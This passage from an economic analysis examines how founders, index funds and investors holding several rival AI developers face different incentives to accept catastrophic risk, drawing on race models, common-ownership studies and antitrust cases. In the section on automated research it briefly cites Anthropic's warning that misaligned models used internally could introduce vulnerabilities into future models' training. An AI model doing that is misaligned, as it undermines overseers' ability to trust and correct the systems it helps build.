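A serious objection to this argument is that the decision rule assumes the founder cares only about the average result, which is rarely true of people with one large asset. The founder in the example has a 90 percent chance of going from $8 billion to $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Many people would refuse, because each additional billion matters less to them than the one before. The fund's 5 percent of the developer, by contrast, is only 0.4 percent of its portfolio, so losing it would hardly matter. On this view, undiversified owners are more cautious than diversified ones because the company's failure would ruin them too.

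The best evidence for the objection is Faccio, Marchica and Mura's *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2011). They studied 46,691 European companies between 1999 and 2007, almost 95 percent of them privately held. To find each company's largest ultimate owner, who controlled 64 percent of the votes on average, they traced its shares through any intermediate companies. They counted the other companies in which that owner held shares. Their main measure of risk was how much a company's operating profit, as a share of its assets, varied over at least five years.

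Companies with more diversified owners took more risk. Profits were roughly 7.5 percent more volatile at companies whose owner was at the 75th percentile of diversification than at those whose owner was at the 25th. The more diversified owner held about nine times as many companies. This estimate controls for the company's size, age, debt, growth, profitability, industry and country, and for the size of the owner's stake. When Faccio and colleagues also controlled for fixed differences between owners, such as a lasting taste for risk, the figure fell to 5.4 percent.

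Diversified owners might choose riskier companies rather than make companies riskier. To test this, Faccio and colleagues studied 2,185 owners who made large acquisitions. Afterward, profit volatility at the companies these owners already held rose from 5.0 to 5.5 on the study's scale. Choice of company alone can't easily explain that increase, but an owner may decide to expand and to take more risk for the same reason.

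They also examined 84 companies that passed to an heir. The heirs were slightly less diversified than their predecessors, with an average of 3.8 companies instead of 4.1, and volatility fell from 4.1 to 3.5. By the study's main estimate, such a small change in diversification should have lowered volatility by only about 0.02, so most of the fall probably had another cause.

Faccio and colleagues found that owners with larger stakes tended to be less diversified, but the correlation was only −0.31, and they warn against using one property as a proxy for the other. More than half of the largest owners held stakes in a single company, while one held stakes in 972. With diversification held constant, larger stakes went with more risk, so concentrated stakes and undiversified wealth had opposite effects. The study's coefficients imply that diversification had only about a tenth as large an effect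 at listed companies as at private ones. Among frontier developers, Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026.

Simkovic reaches a similar conclusion by theory, using an extreme example. An investor holds small stakes in thousands of nuclear power plants, each a separate company with limited liability, and the plants' accidents are unrelated to one another. Even a cautious investor should want every plant to skimp on maintenance, because the investor shares in the savings from all of them and loses only one small stake in any single disaster.

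### Risk to the company and risk to everyone else

The objection is right about risks to the company, but it is much less relevant to risks to others, which are the subject of the portfolio argument. Faccio and colleagues measured swings in a company's profits after subtracting the average for its industry and country, so a company that poisoned a river every year without ever paying for the damage could count as very safe.

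A founder's fear of ruin therefore protects the public only from accidents that would also ruin the developer. That fear also does not increase with the damage to the public. The founder in the example loses $8 billion whether the accident costs the rest of the economy $2.4 trillion or ten times as much.

Selling some shares can weaken even that protection. A founder who has moved $4 billion into an index fund no longer has to fear poverty if the developer fails, so they can take bigger risks. Yet with a ratio of 250, they still have almost no financial reason to care about damage elsewhere. If they also keep control, this may be the worst combination for the public. Bauguess and colleagues found that companies increased capital spending when insiders sold large parts of their stakes. This is consistent with insiders becoming bolder after selling, though higher spending doesn't necessarily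 mean more danger to anyone.

The nuclear example also shows a weakness in the case for diversified owners, who have a financial reason for restraint only when the harm reaches other things they own. Simkovic's investor profits from poor maintenance because the losses fall on the public and do not reduce the value of the investor's other shares. If a disaster also shut down factories and bankrupted insurers in which the investor held shares, the same investor might want better maintenance.

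### A scandal, a cyberattack and human extinction

Suppose a developer faked its safety results, and its customers left when they found out. An undiversified founder could lose everything. Other companies would lose little, and the developer's rivals would gain customers, so a fund with shares in those rivals would recover part of its loss. In this case an undiversified founder is safer to have in charge than a diversified owner, the opposite of what the portfolio argument suggests.

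A cyberattack is different because the developer may survive it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure without help, causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in property damage. If a criminal used such a model, the victims might struggle to prove that the developer had been careless. The founder's fear of ruin would then provide little protection, and the costs would fall on banks, manufacturers and power companies that the fund also owns.

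Even so, the fund would not object to every such risk. Friedman cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. If a cyberattack cost other companies that much, the step would have to raise the probability of an attack by 40 percentage points before the expected loss reached the developer's $50 billion gain. With any smaller increase, the fund would profit from the step too.

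The larger the disaster, the smaller the increase in risk that should make the fund object. Friedman also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a quarter of such a cost fell on shareholders of other companies, the fund should object to a step that made the disaster 1.25 percent more likely. The founder who owns only developer shares would still have no financial reason to object, unless the disaster also hurt the developer.

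The decision rule gives an absurd answer for human extinction. If the 10 percent chance in the example were a chance of extinction, the rule would still credit the founder with an expected gain of $1 billion, because the developer's shareholders would lose the same $400 billion with the same probability. But extinction would kill the founder, the fund's manager and everyone whose savings the fund holds. It would also leave no one to bring a lawsuit, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that governments charge developers fees based on their estimated risk. Such fees could affect owners' decisions before a catastrophe, while they still had something to lose.

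Undiversified wealth could still make the gamble more tempting. If the step succeeds, the founder's $8 billion becomes $10 billion, while someone with $8 billion spread across the whole market gains only about $8 million from the developer's success. But both already have more money than they could easily spend, and both would die if the step failed, so their different holdings are unlikely to decide whether they accept a 10 percent chance of death.

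Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, according to Friedman. Someone who believes this and keeps building AI probably has reasons beyond the value of their shares, such as the good they expect AI to do or the belief that rivals would build it anyway. Musk has said of humanoid robots and AI that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

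A diversified portfolio would also not account for most of what extinction would destroy. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh described extinction as the loss of the entire future stream of welfare. Most of that welfare would belong to people who have not yet been born, and no one owns shares in their lives. Alex Friedman may still be right that large institutions should treat existential risk as a binding category, but diversification gives them little reason to care about extinction beyond the reasons the founders already have.

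Ownership matters most for disasters between these cases, large enough to damage the whole economy but survivable for the founder and, often, for the developer. With $50 billion to gain, the index fund should object once the expected losses to other companies exceed $50 billion. The founder who has sold half their shares would have no financial reason to object until those losses exceeded $12.5 trillion. For losses between those two figures, which a severe pandemic or a long power grid failure could cause, the fund and the founder would want opposite things, and the decision would depend on who had the votes.

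## Winner-take-all payoffs for the owners of a single developer

The decision rule took the developer's gain from a risky step, *G*, as given. Part of that gain may be new value, such as products that nobody else would have made, and part may be business taken from rivals. An index fund that also owns the rivals gains nothing when business moves from one of its companies to another. The owners of a single developer keep the whole gain, so the more business the developer can take from rivals, the further their interests diverge from the fund's.

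In a winner-take-all market, nearly all of the reward goes to the developer that finishes first. A slightly better product, or the same product released a few months earlier, can decide which developer gets it. Many large markets work differently. For example, a car maker that falls a year behind its rivals loses some customers but stays in business.

A natural monopoly is different because it depends on costs. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that one arises when a single company can serve a market more cheaply than two could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then *C*(*Q*) is less than *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂) however two companies divide that quantity. A natural monopoly may not earn its owners much if the government regulates its prices. A patent race, by contrast, has one winner even if dozens of companies could make the new drug equally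 cheaply.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

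The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care whose AI succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

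Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

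*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at total safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second, *Δ*. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so its payoff from winning would be at most *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff from staying behind is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. It stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70 percent risk of disaster.

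In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning safely. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
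| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity, more teams and more knowledge of capabilities all increase the danger here, though the last two have exceptions. When *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0 percent danger against 4.7 percent), because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When *µ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

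The danger is also lower when *µ* is high, because skill then matters more than risk-taking. When *µ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and take no precautions.

People seem to respond to falling behind much as the weak teams do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind in a race game led human participants to make less safe choices. The players were not developers or their owners, so the experiment is better evidence about how people behave in races than about how much safety a real company would give up.

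### From teams to owners

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. Ownership can also change enmity. Suppose an owner would receive a fraction *a* of the prize if one developer won and *b* if its rival won. The rival's success is then worth *b*/*a* as much to the owner as the developer's, so the owner's financial enmity is 1 − *b*/*a*.

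If an owner of one developer has no shares in its rival, their enmity toward the rival is 1, meaning that the rival's success would be as bad for them financially as a disaster, since either would make their shares worthless. This is true even if they like and trust the people who run the rival. An investor with equal stakes in both developers has an enmity of 0 and no financial reason to sacrifice safety to help one of them win.

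In a hypothetical race, two equally good developers compete for a $1 trillion prize, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by cutting safety. If its owners have no stake in the rival, this raises their expected payoff from $500 billion to $600 billion, and the rival's owners lose the same $100 billion. Cutting safety creates no value overall, so an investor who holds both developers equally gains nothing and bears the added risk.

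The owners of a single developer would accept a considerable chance of disaster. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $1 trillion, and being less careful raises one developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose also that if this developer wins, its AI has a probability *d* of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. Its owners then expect $600 billion × (1 − *d*), which is more than the $500 billion they would expect from being careful as long as *d* is less than one-sixth. If *d* is 10 percent, they expect $540 billion. An investor who owned half of each developer would expect $470 billion instead of $500 billion, before counting any damage to the rest of their portfolio.

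The rival's owners can do the same arithmetic. If both developers cut safety, the race is even again, but each is worth only $450 billion because of the 10 percent risk. A developer that stayed careful while the other did not would be worth $400 billion. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting safety whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

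*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is not a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-developer example, each side chooses once and cannot respond to the other. If each could watch the other and respond, holding back might be the better choice. But that requires each side to expect the other to hold back too, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that the company will not slow development unless the whole industry does.

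The result for the investor who owns both developers depends on the prize being fixed. If racing made the prize worth 5 percent more, either by enlarging it or by bringing it forward, an investor with half of each developer would gain $25 billion before counting the risk. The example also assumes that no third developer can win, that the prize is worth the same whoever wins it, and that owners care only about the average result. In practice, investors who hold rivals seldom own equal percentages of them, so they may still prefer one winner to another.

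The arithmetic would be the same if the two developers split the market and cutting safety raised one developer's share from 50 to 60 percent. Winner-take-all markets are more dangerous because a much smaller lead can bring the same gain.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a lead earns a developer an extra $200 billion of profit a year. If rivals catch up in six months, the lead is worth about $100 billion. If they never catch up, it is worth $2 trillion to an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return. A permanent lead is therefore worth about 20 times as much as a six-month one in a market of the same size.

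Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, argue that leads in AI don't last long. They are responding to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly and should perhaps be regulated like railways and power companies. One reason it might be a monopoly is that training a frontier model is expensive but answering each additional question is cheap, so a company with more customers has lower average costs. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect a popular model to collect more data from its users, which would improve the model and attract more users.

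Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are too small compared with the market to keep competitors out. OpenAI spent roughly $100 million training GPT-4, and estimates for GPT-5 are closer to $1 billion. They put the cost of answering users' questions at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can avoid most of the cost of entry. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a follower that spends far less need not be far behind. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible, but they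 point out that others can now use the results.

User data matters less than it once did, in their view, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good problems with answers that a computer can check are scarce, but a developer can create them without users.

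If competition keeps profit margins low, AI could be an enormous market that earns its owners only modest returns. Goldstein and Salib describe one scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion in 2045, but competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, about the same as a grocery chain's. Each would earn $100 billion a year. At 20 times its profits, such a company would be worth $2 trillion in 2045, or roughly $330 billion today to an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return. Buyers in Anthropic's offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so they presumably expected much higher margins or much faster growth.

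Rough evidence on how quickly rivals catch up mostly suggests that leads are short. Goldstein and Salib, citing an article from November 2024, write that developers who publish their models for anyone to download consistently match the frontier of six months earlier. They also say that DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 within a year, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, 21 months later.

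The frontier companies have also kept overtaking each other, and a lead that can be lost within a quarter is worth far less than a permanent one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this growth disappointing and attributes it partly to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

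Developers may still be careless when leads are short. Goldstein and Salib think today's AI market may be close to ideal for innovation, because a developer earns high profits while it is ahead and followers soon force it to improve again. They set aside the danger that AI poses to humanity as a separate question from market power. But the pressure to improve could also lead a developer to release each new model too early, even though no single release decides the race.

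Falling behind is also becoming more expensive. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion of computing commitments, some with minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their spending relatively quickly. The commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the payments will be spread over time and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. A developer with such commitments could go bankrupt after losing its lead, even in a market with room for several companies. Its owners would then lose almost as much as they would in the model.

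### When AI does the research

Goldstein and Salib do not address the best argument for a permanent lead. If AI carries out AI research, the developer with the best model can do the fastest research and use it to build an even better model. Rivals with weaker models would progress more slowly, so the lead would grow, whereas fast followers have so far tended to close such leads.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement, which it also calls "closing the loop", as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached that stage and might never do so. It also says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean that research is eight times as fast, since much of the code may be unimportant and experiments still need time and chips.

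Anthropic told investors something similar before its listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". According to Mills, Anthropic also said its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

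In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. This is his reading of a long legal document, and companies use such documents to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong. Even if Anthropic expects to lose without closing the loop, the first developer to close it wouldn't necessarily stay ahead forever, since several might close it within a few months of each other.

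A lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has AI that is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to two months, the same lead would make its AI eight times as capable. Followers could still match each of the leader's models six months later while falling further behind in capability.

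The leader could make such an advantage permanent if research is limited mainly by ideas, since its better AI could keep widening the lead, but rivals with more chips could catch up if chips are the main limit. The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own use, though it would give up the revenue from selling them.

Owners do not need to be sure that a lead would be permanent to have a reason to race. Suppose they think the next lead has a 10 percent chance of being permanent and worth $2 trillion, and a 90 percent chance of lasting six months and being worth $100 billion. The lead is then worth $290 billion on average, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the unlikely case. Evidence that rivals usually catch up would therefore do little to reduce the incentive to race for an owner who thinks the next lead might last.

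Automated research could also make winning more dangerous. Anthropic warned, in a passage Nolan quotes, that misaligned behavior by the models it uses internally could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". The developer that relies most on its own AI to get ahead may therefore have the most AI work to check and the least time to do so.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' profits

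OpenAI once limited how much its investors could receive from a winner-take-all payoff. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples for later ones. One of those first investors who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

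A cap on investors' returns takes away the reward for gambling on a larger success. Suppose the cap is $1 trillion and investors can choose between a certain $1 trillion and a 20 percent chance of $10 trillion. The gamble would be worth $2 trillion on average without the cap, and they might take it, but with the cap it is worth $200 billion to them.

A cap on investors' returns does much less to stop them from cutting safety in order to win at all. In the race between two developers, the owners accepted any chance of disaster below one-sixth. A cap that halved their prize would leave that limit unchanged, because it would halve their expected payoff from both the careful choice and the reckless one.

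The cap makes more difference to investors with other wealth at risk. The founder in the previous section who sold half their stake would object to the risky step only if it caused losses elsewhere of more than $12.5 trillion. If a cap cut their gain from the step to a tenth, they would object to losses above $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's cap also did not limit its rivals' payoffs. A windfall clause is a developer's promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits, and it could cover the whole industry if every developer made one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study such promises. In that model's terms, a windfall clause could reduce enmity by making a rival's victory less bad for the losers, but only if the losers value what the winner gives away.

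OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 recapitalization. Investors had pressed for a change, and SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different reason in a May 2025 letter to employees. He wrote that capped profits had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. If he is right about the market, few investors would ever have earned enough to reach the highest caps, so removing them changed little. But if automated research lets one developer pull far ahead, the caps would have applied in the situation they were meant for, and without them OpenAI's investors can keep their full share of the profits.

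## Investors who own stakes in several rival developers

Common ownership means the same investor holds stakes in competing companies. As in the two-developer race, an investor with equal stakes has no financial reason to care which developer wins. Whether it has a financial reason to care about harm to anyone else depends on what it owns outside AI.

To see the difference, split *G* in the formula *sG* − *mL* into new value, *N*, and business taken from rivals, *T*. An investor owns a fraction *s* of the developer, *r* of its rivals and *m* of all companies outside AI, which lose *L*. Its wealth changes by

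*sN* + (*s* − *r*)*T* − *mL*.

Equal stakes in every developer make *r* equal to *s*, so *T* drops out. Only holdings outside AI bring in *L*.

Suppose the step creates $10 billion of new value, takes $40 billion from rivals and costs companies outside AI $200 billion. A fund that owns 1 percent of this developer and nothing else gains $500 million. A fund that owns 1 percent of every developer gains $100 million, so it still favors the step, though less strongly. An index fund that owns 1 percent of every company loses $1.9 billion.

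### Accidents that would destroy every developer

A common owner has reason to fear an accident that would wipe out the developers themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all of them.

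When the three developers compete, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that period is 75 percent. If they all follow a shared rule that maximizes their combined payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. An investor with equal stakes in all three would want them to follow that rule.

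Gan attributes the difference to two forces, competition for the prize and the danger that each developer's speed creates for the others. At racing speed, if all three developers took a month longer, cumulative hazard (the monthly danger summed over the whole period) would fall by 0.083. Waiting costs 0.0025 a month in delayed profits. A developer that delayed alone would achieve only a third of that reduction in hazard, so without a prize to win, it would wait whenever the industry-wide reduction exceeded 0.0075. The reduction is far larger than that, so the prize must be what keeps the developers racing.

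If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in that chance between racing and the common rule. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. These shares depend on whether the contest is removed first or second. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first case and 44 percent in the second.

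These numbers depend heavily on their inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. The combined payoff leaves out losses to everyone except the developers. The common owner in this model is cautious because a catastrophe would make its shares worthless, and it would have no such reason to prevent a cyberattack that the developers survived.

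### Who holds more than one developer

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – | Nova |
| Google | – | Yes | Yes | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | MAI |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Joined xAI's January 2026 round | Nemotron |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Yes | Yes | Joined xAI's January 2026 round | – |
| Fidelity | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
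| BlackRock funds | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Altimeter, Blackstone, Coatue, D1, D. E. Shaw, Dragoneer, Insight, Sequoia, T. Rowe Price, Temasek | Yes | Yes | – | – |

A dash means that no stake appears in the announcements and filings used to compile the table. Most entries record a purchase, so the investor may have sold the stake since.

OpenAI (2026) named its main investors when it closed its latest round, for $122 billion, on March 31. Anthropic (2026) did the same for a $65 billion round on May 28. Twelve financial investors appear on both lists, including Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, three of the four firms that led Anthropic's round. BlackRock's funds were on OpenAI's list and had joined an earlier Anthropic round (Anthropic, 2025).

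Nvidia, MGX and Fidelity also backed xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). xAI did not say how much of the $20 billion was debt. Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026) confirms that Fidelity held SpaceX shares after the listing and reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, is by far the largest institutional holder because of a $900 million investment in 2015. Tolomia (2026) puts Alphabet's stake at roughly 6 percent. Google therefore has an interest in three frontier developers, including its own.

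Few of these investors are neutral between the developers, because their stakes are so unequal. In the earlier example of a race for a $1 trillion prize, owners with no stake in the rival would accept up to a one-in-six chance of disaster. For an owner with financial enmity *e*, the limit is *e*/6.

In March, *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) estimated that Microsoft owned 23 percent of OpenAI and 1.3 percent of Anthropic. On those figures, Microsoft's enmity toward Anthropic was 0.94, and it would have accepted a 15.7 percent risk to help OpenAI win, barely less than an owner of OpenAI alone. Nvidia, with an estimated 4 percent of OpenAI and 2.6 percent of Anthropic, would have accepted only a 5.8 percent risk. These calculations assume that the prize would be the same whichever developer won, and they ignore what the investors sell to the developers.

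Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic, and its first $15 billion investment in OpenAI bought about 1.8 percent of that company, which gives Amazon an enmity of 0.88 toward OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon's other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If Amazon invests that money on the same terms, its enmity would fall to about 0.6.

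OpenAI once tried to limit this overlap. In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in a $6.6 billion round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later denied under oath that there was a general ban. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. This condition most restricts the investors best placed to influence two developers at once. By 2026, the developers needed so much money that excluding everyone who backed a rival would have been costly.

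### Evidence from airlines and drug startups

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), compared changes in fares on US airline routes between 2001 and 2014 with changes in how much the airlines on each route shared the same investors. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also tested this link using BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager, which changed the ownership of many airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

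Their measure assumes that an airline's managers give some weight to a rival's profits:

weight = Σ *γᵢbᵢ* / Σ *γᵢaᵢ*.

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are shareholder *i*'s stakes in the airline and the rival, and *γᵢ* is the shareholder's influence over the airline. The measure combines these weights with the airlines' market shares on each route.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) reexamined the airline data and attributed the correlation between common ownership and fares to the market shares used to measure common ownership, not to ownership itself. The results also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines during bankruptcy. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and found that ordinary competition explained prices better than common ownership did.

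Another objection is that nobody has seen a fund manager tell an airline to raise fares. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz answer that no instruction is necessary. They found that executives' pay depends less on their company's performance where common ownership is greater, which would give executives less reason to compete hard. The airline result is still too disputed to support a prediction about AI.

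Venture capital is a closer comparison. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor followed individual drug projects at startups and the venture funds behind them. When a fund also owned a competitor that was ahead, it tended to hold back the lagging startup's project, withhold money or redirect its research. Dropping a duplicate project saves the fund the cost of developing the same drug twice.

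So far, AI investors have bought into both OpenAI and Anthropic within about two months, rather than dropping the laggard. They may not yet know which developer that is. If one fell clearly behind and its shared investors stopped funding it, fewer developers would be racing. But a developer that expected this would have even more reason to avoid falling behind, perhaps by cutting back on safety.

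Ángel López and Xavier Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, show why common ownership could speed up research. In their model, research lowers a company's costs, and some of the benefit goes to its rivals. A company whose owners also hold stakes in those rivals counts the rivals' benefit as a gain. It does more research than it would under separate ownership if enough of the benefit reaches rivals, and less if little does. AI developers copy each other quickly, so common owners might want more research on capabilities as well as safety.

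Gan's model leads to a different conclusion about leakage. If every developer published its findings at once, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. López and Vives leave out this danger. Whether common owners would want faster research therefore depends on how much they expect it to endanger the developers.

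### Stakes without votes

Common owners' interests matter only if those owners can affect a developer's decisions. A shareholder without influence has a *γᵢ* of zero and drops out of the weight formula, however large its stake. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic. If Anthropic's co-founders own no shares in rivals, the weight on those rivals' profits is zero. The investors in the table do not appoint OpenAI's board.

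Google is the important exception because it doesn't need votes at Anthropic. It can slow Gemini, which it controls, and still collect 13.4 percent of the gain if Anthropic wins. Page and Brin, who make that decision, share in the gain through their Alphabet stock. But this gives them only a weak reason to slow down, lowering the chance of disaster they should accept in the race example from 16.7 to 14.4 percent.

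Slowing Gemini would also do little for safety if the other developers continued at full speed. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow only partway to that pace.

Investors without votes can still withhold money, but common owners have been funding rival developers. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more resources per company always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, although whether they make it more dangerous depends on the size of the market. A fund that invests in two rivals to protect itself against picking the wrong one may therefore speed up their race, even though it has no interest in their racing each other.

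### When restraint looks like collusion

If common owners did slow the race, they would do so by reducing competition. Gan and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* both find that racing is more dangerous when there are more independent rivals, but antitrust law exists largely to keep rivals independent.

The Clayton Act, the main US law on anticompetitive acquisitions, exempts shares bought "solely for investment", as long as the holder doesn't use them to lessen competition. A fund is therefore legally safest if it does nothing about racing. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal output. The alleged conduct is close to what Condon's theory predicts of diversified owners. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025.

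Developers face a similar problem when they deal directly with each other. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The four plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

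The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

US antitrust law does not prohibit companies from merely behaving alike, so the plaintiffs must show an agreement. The evidence Huamani describes consists of public statements, not shareholdings. But Google owns parts of Anthropic and SpaceX, two of its three co-defendants, and courts may consider a shared financial motive when deciding whether rivals acted together. Google's stakes give it a small reason for restraint, but they could also make that restraint look more suspicious.

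Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) quotes the court's conclusion that the law does not allow a defense "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

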